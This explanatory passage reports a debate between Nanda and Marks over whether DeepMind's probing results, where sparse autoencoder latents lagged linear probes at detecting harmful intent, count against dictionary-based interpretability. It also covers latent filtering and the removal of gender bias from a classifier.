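After the DeepMind results came out, Nanda and Marks disagreed publicly about how to interpret them. According to Nanda, researchers originally hoped that SAEs would not only find the unexpected but also represent each concept crisply and break activations down completely into concepts that people can understand. He thought the probing tests were relevant to these hopes, and that an SAE that fulfilled them should have done better.

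Marks replied that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe generalise. If harmful intent depended a little on each of 200 concepts, a perfect dictionary would contain all 200, but a probe restricted to 20 latents would miss most of them. In his view, the hypothesis being tested was that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought the reasons to believe this hypothesis, which is not about dictionaries, had been fairly weak from the start.

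His objection works well against the probes that used only a few latents, but less well against the test on reconstructions, because that probe could use everything the dictionary had preserved. A complete dictionary would have rebuilt the activations exactly, whereas this one lost 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. So at least one of the DeepMind results counts against the hope of a complete decomposition.

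Nanda answered that the probing test was only one of his reasons, and that the few successes of SAEs seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He would have been content if the latents had performed almost as well as the linear probe. He took a large gap as a sign that the dictionary had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the dictionary was poor.

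They also differed over what a linear probe's success implies for interpretability. Marks argued that a probe used only as a classifier isn't interpretability, because nobody looks at what its direction means. On this view, if such a probe beats a dictionary, the task didn't need interpretability. By the same standard, the DeepMind result supports using probes as detectors, but not targeted investigation as a way to understand models.

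Marks thought a fairer test would have a person read the latents' labels and rule out those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, having a language model rank a task's eight strongest latents by relevance and keeping only the best. On two of three tasks, this improved performance on changed text, by 0.024 and 0.052. Those gains were small compared with what the probes had lost when the text changed, which was 0.35 for the best "living room" latent. Removing irrelevant latents couldn't help much when the relevant one didn't activate on French text.

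Marks puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value on finding problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where researchers know about a problem but have no data that isolates it. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that relied on gender when it read short biographies. They removed the dictionary latents related to gender without needing any examples labelled by gender. For a known concept like this, the dictionary has an advantage over a probe, which needs the labels.

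The example was easier than it looked, because deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this weakens his confidence in the method but not his argument that such problems exist. One reader doubted that these problems would come up often, because a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing data. Neither estimated how much effort the two options would take.
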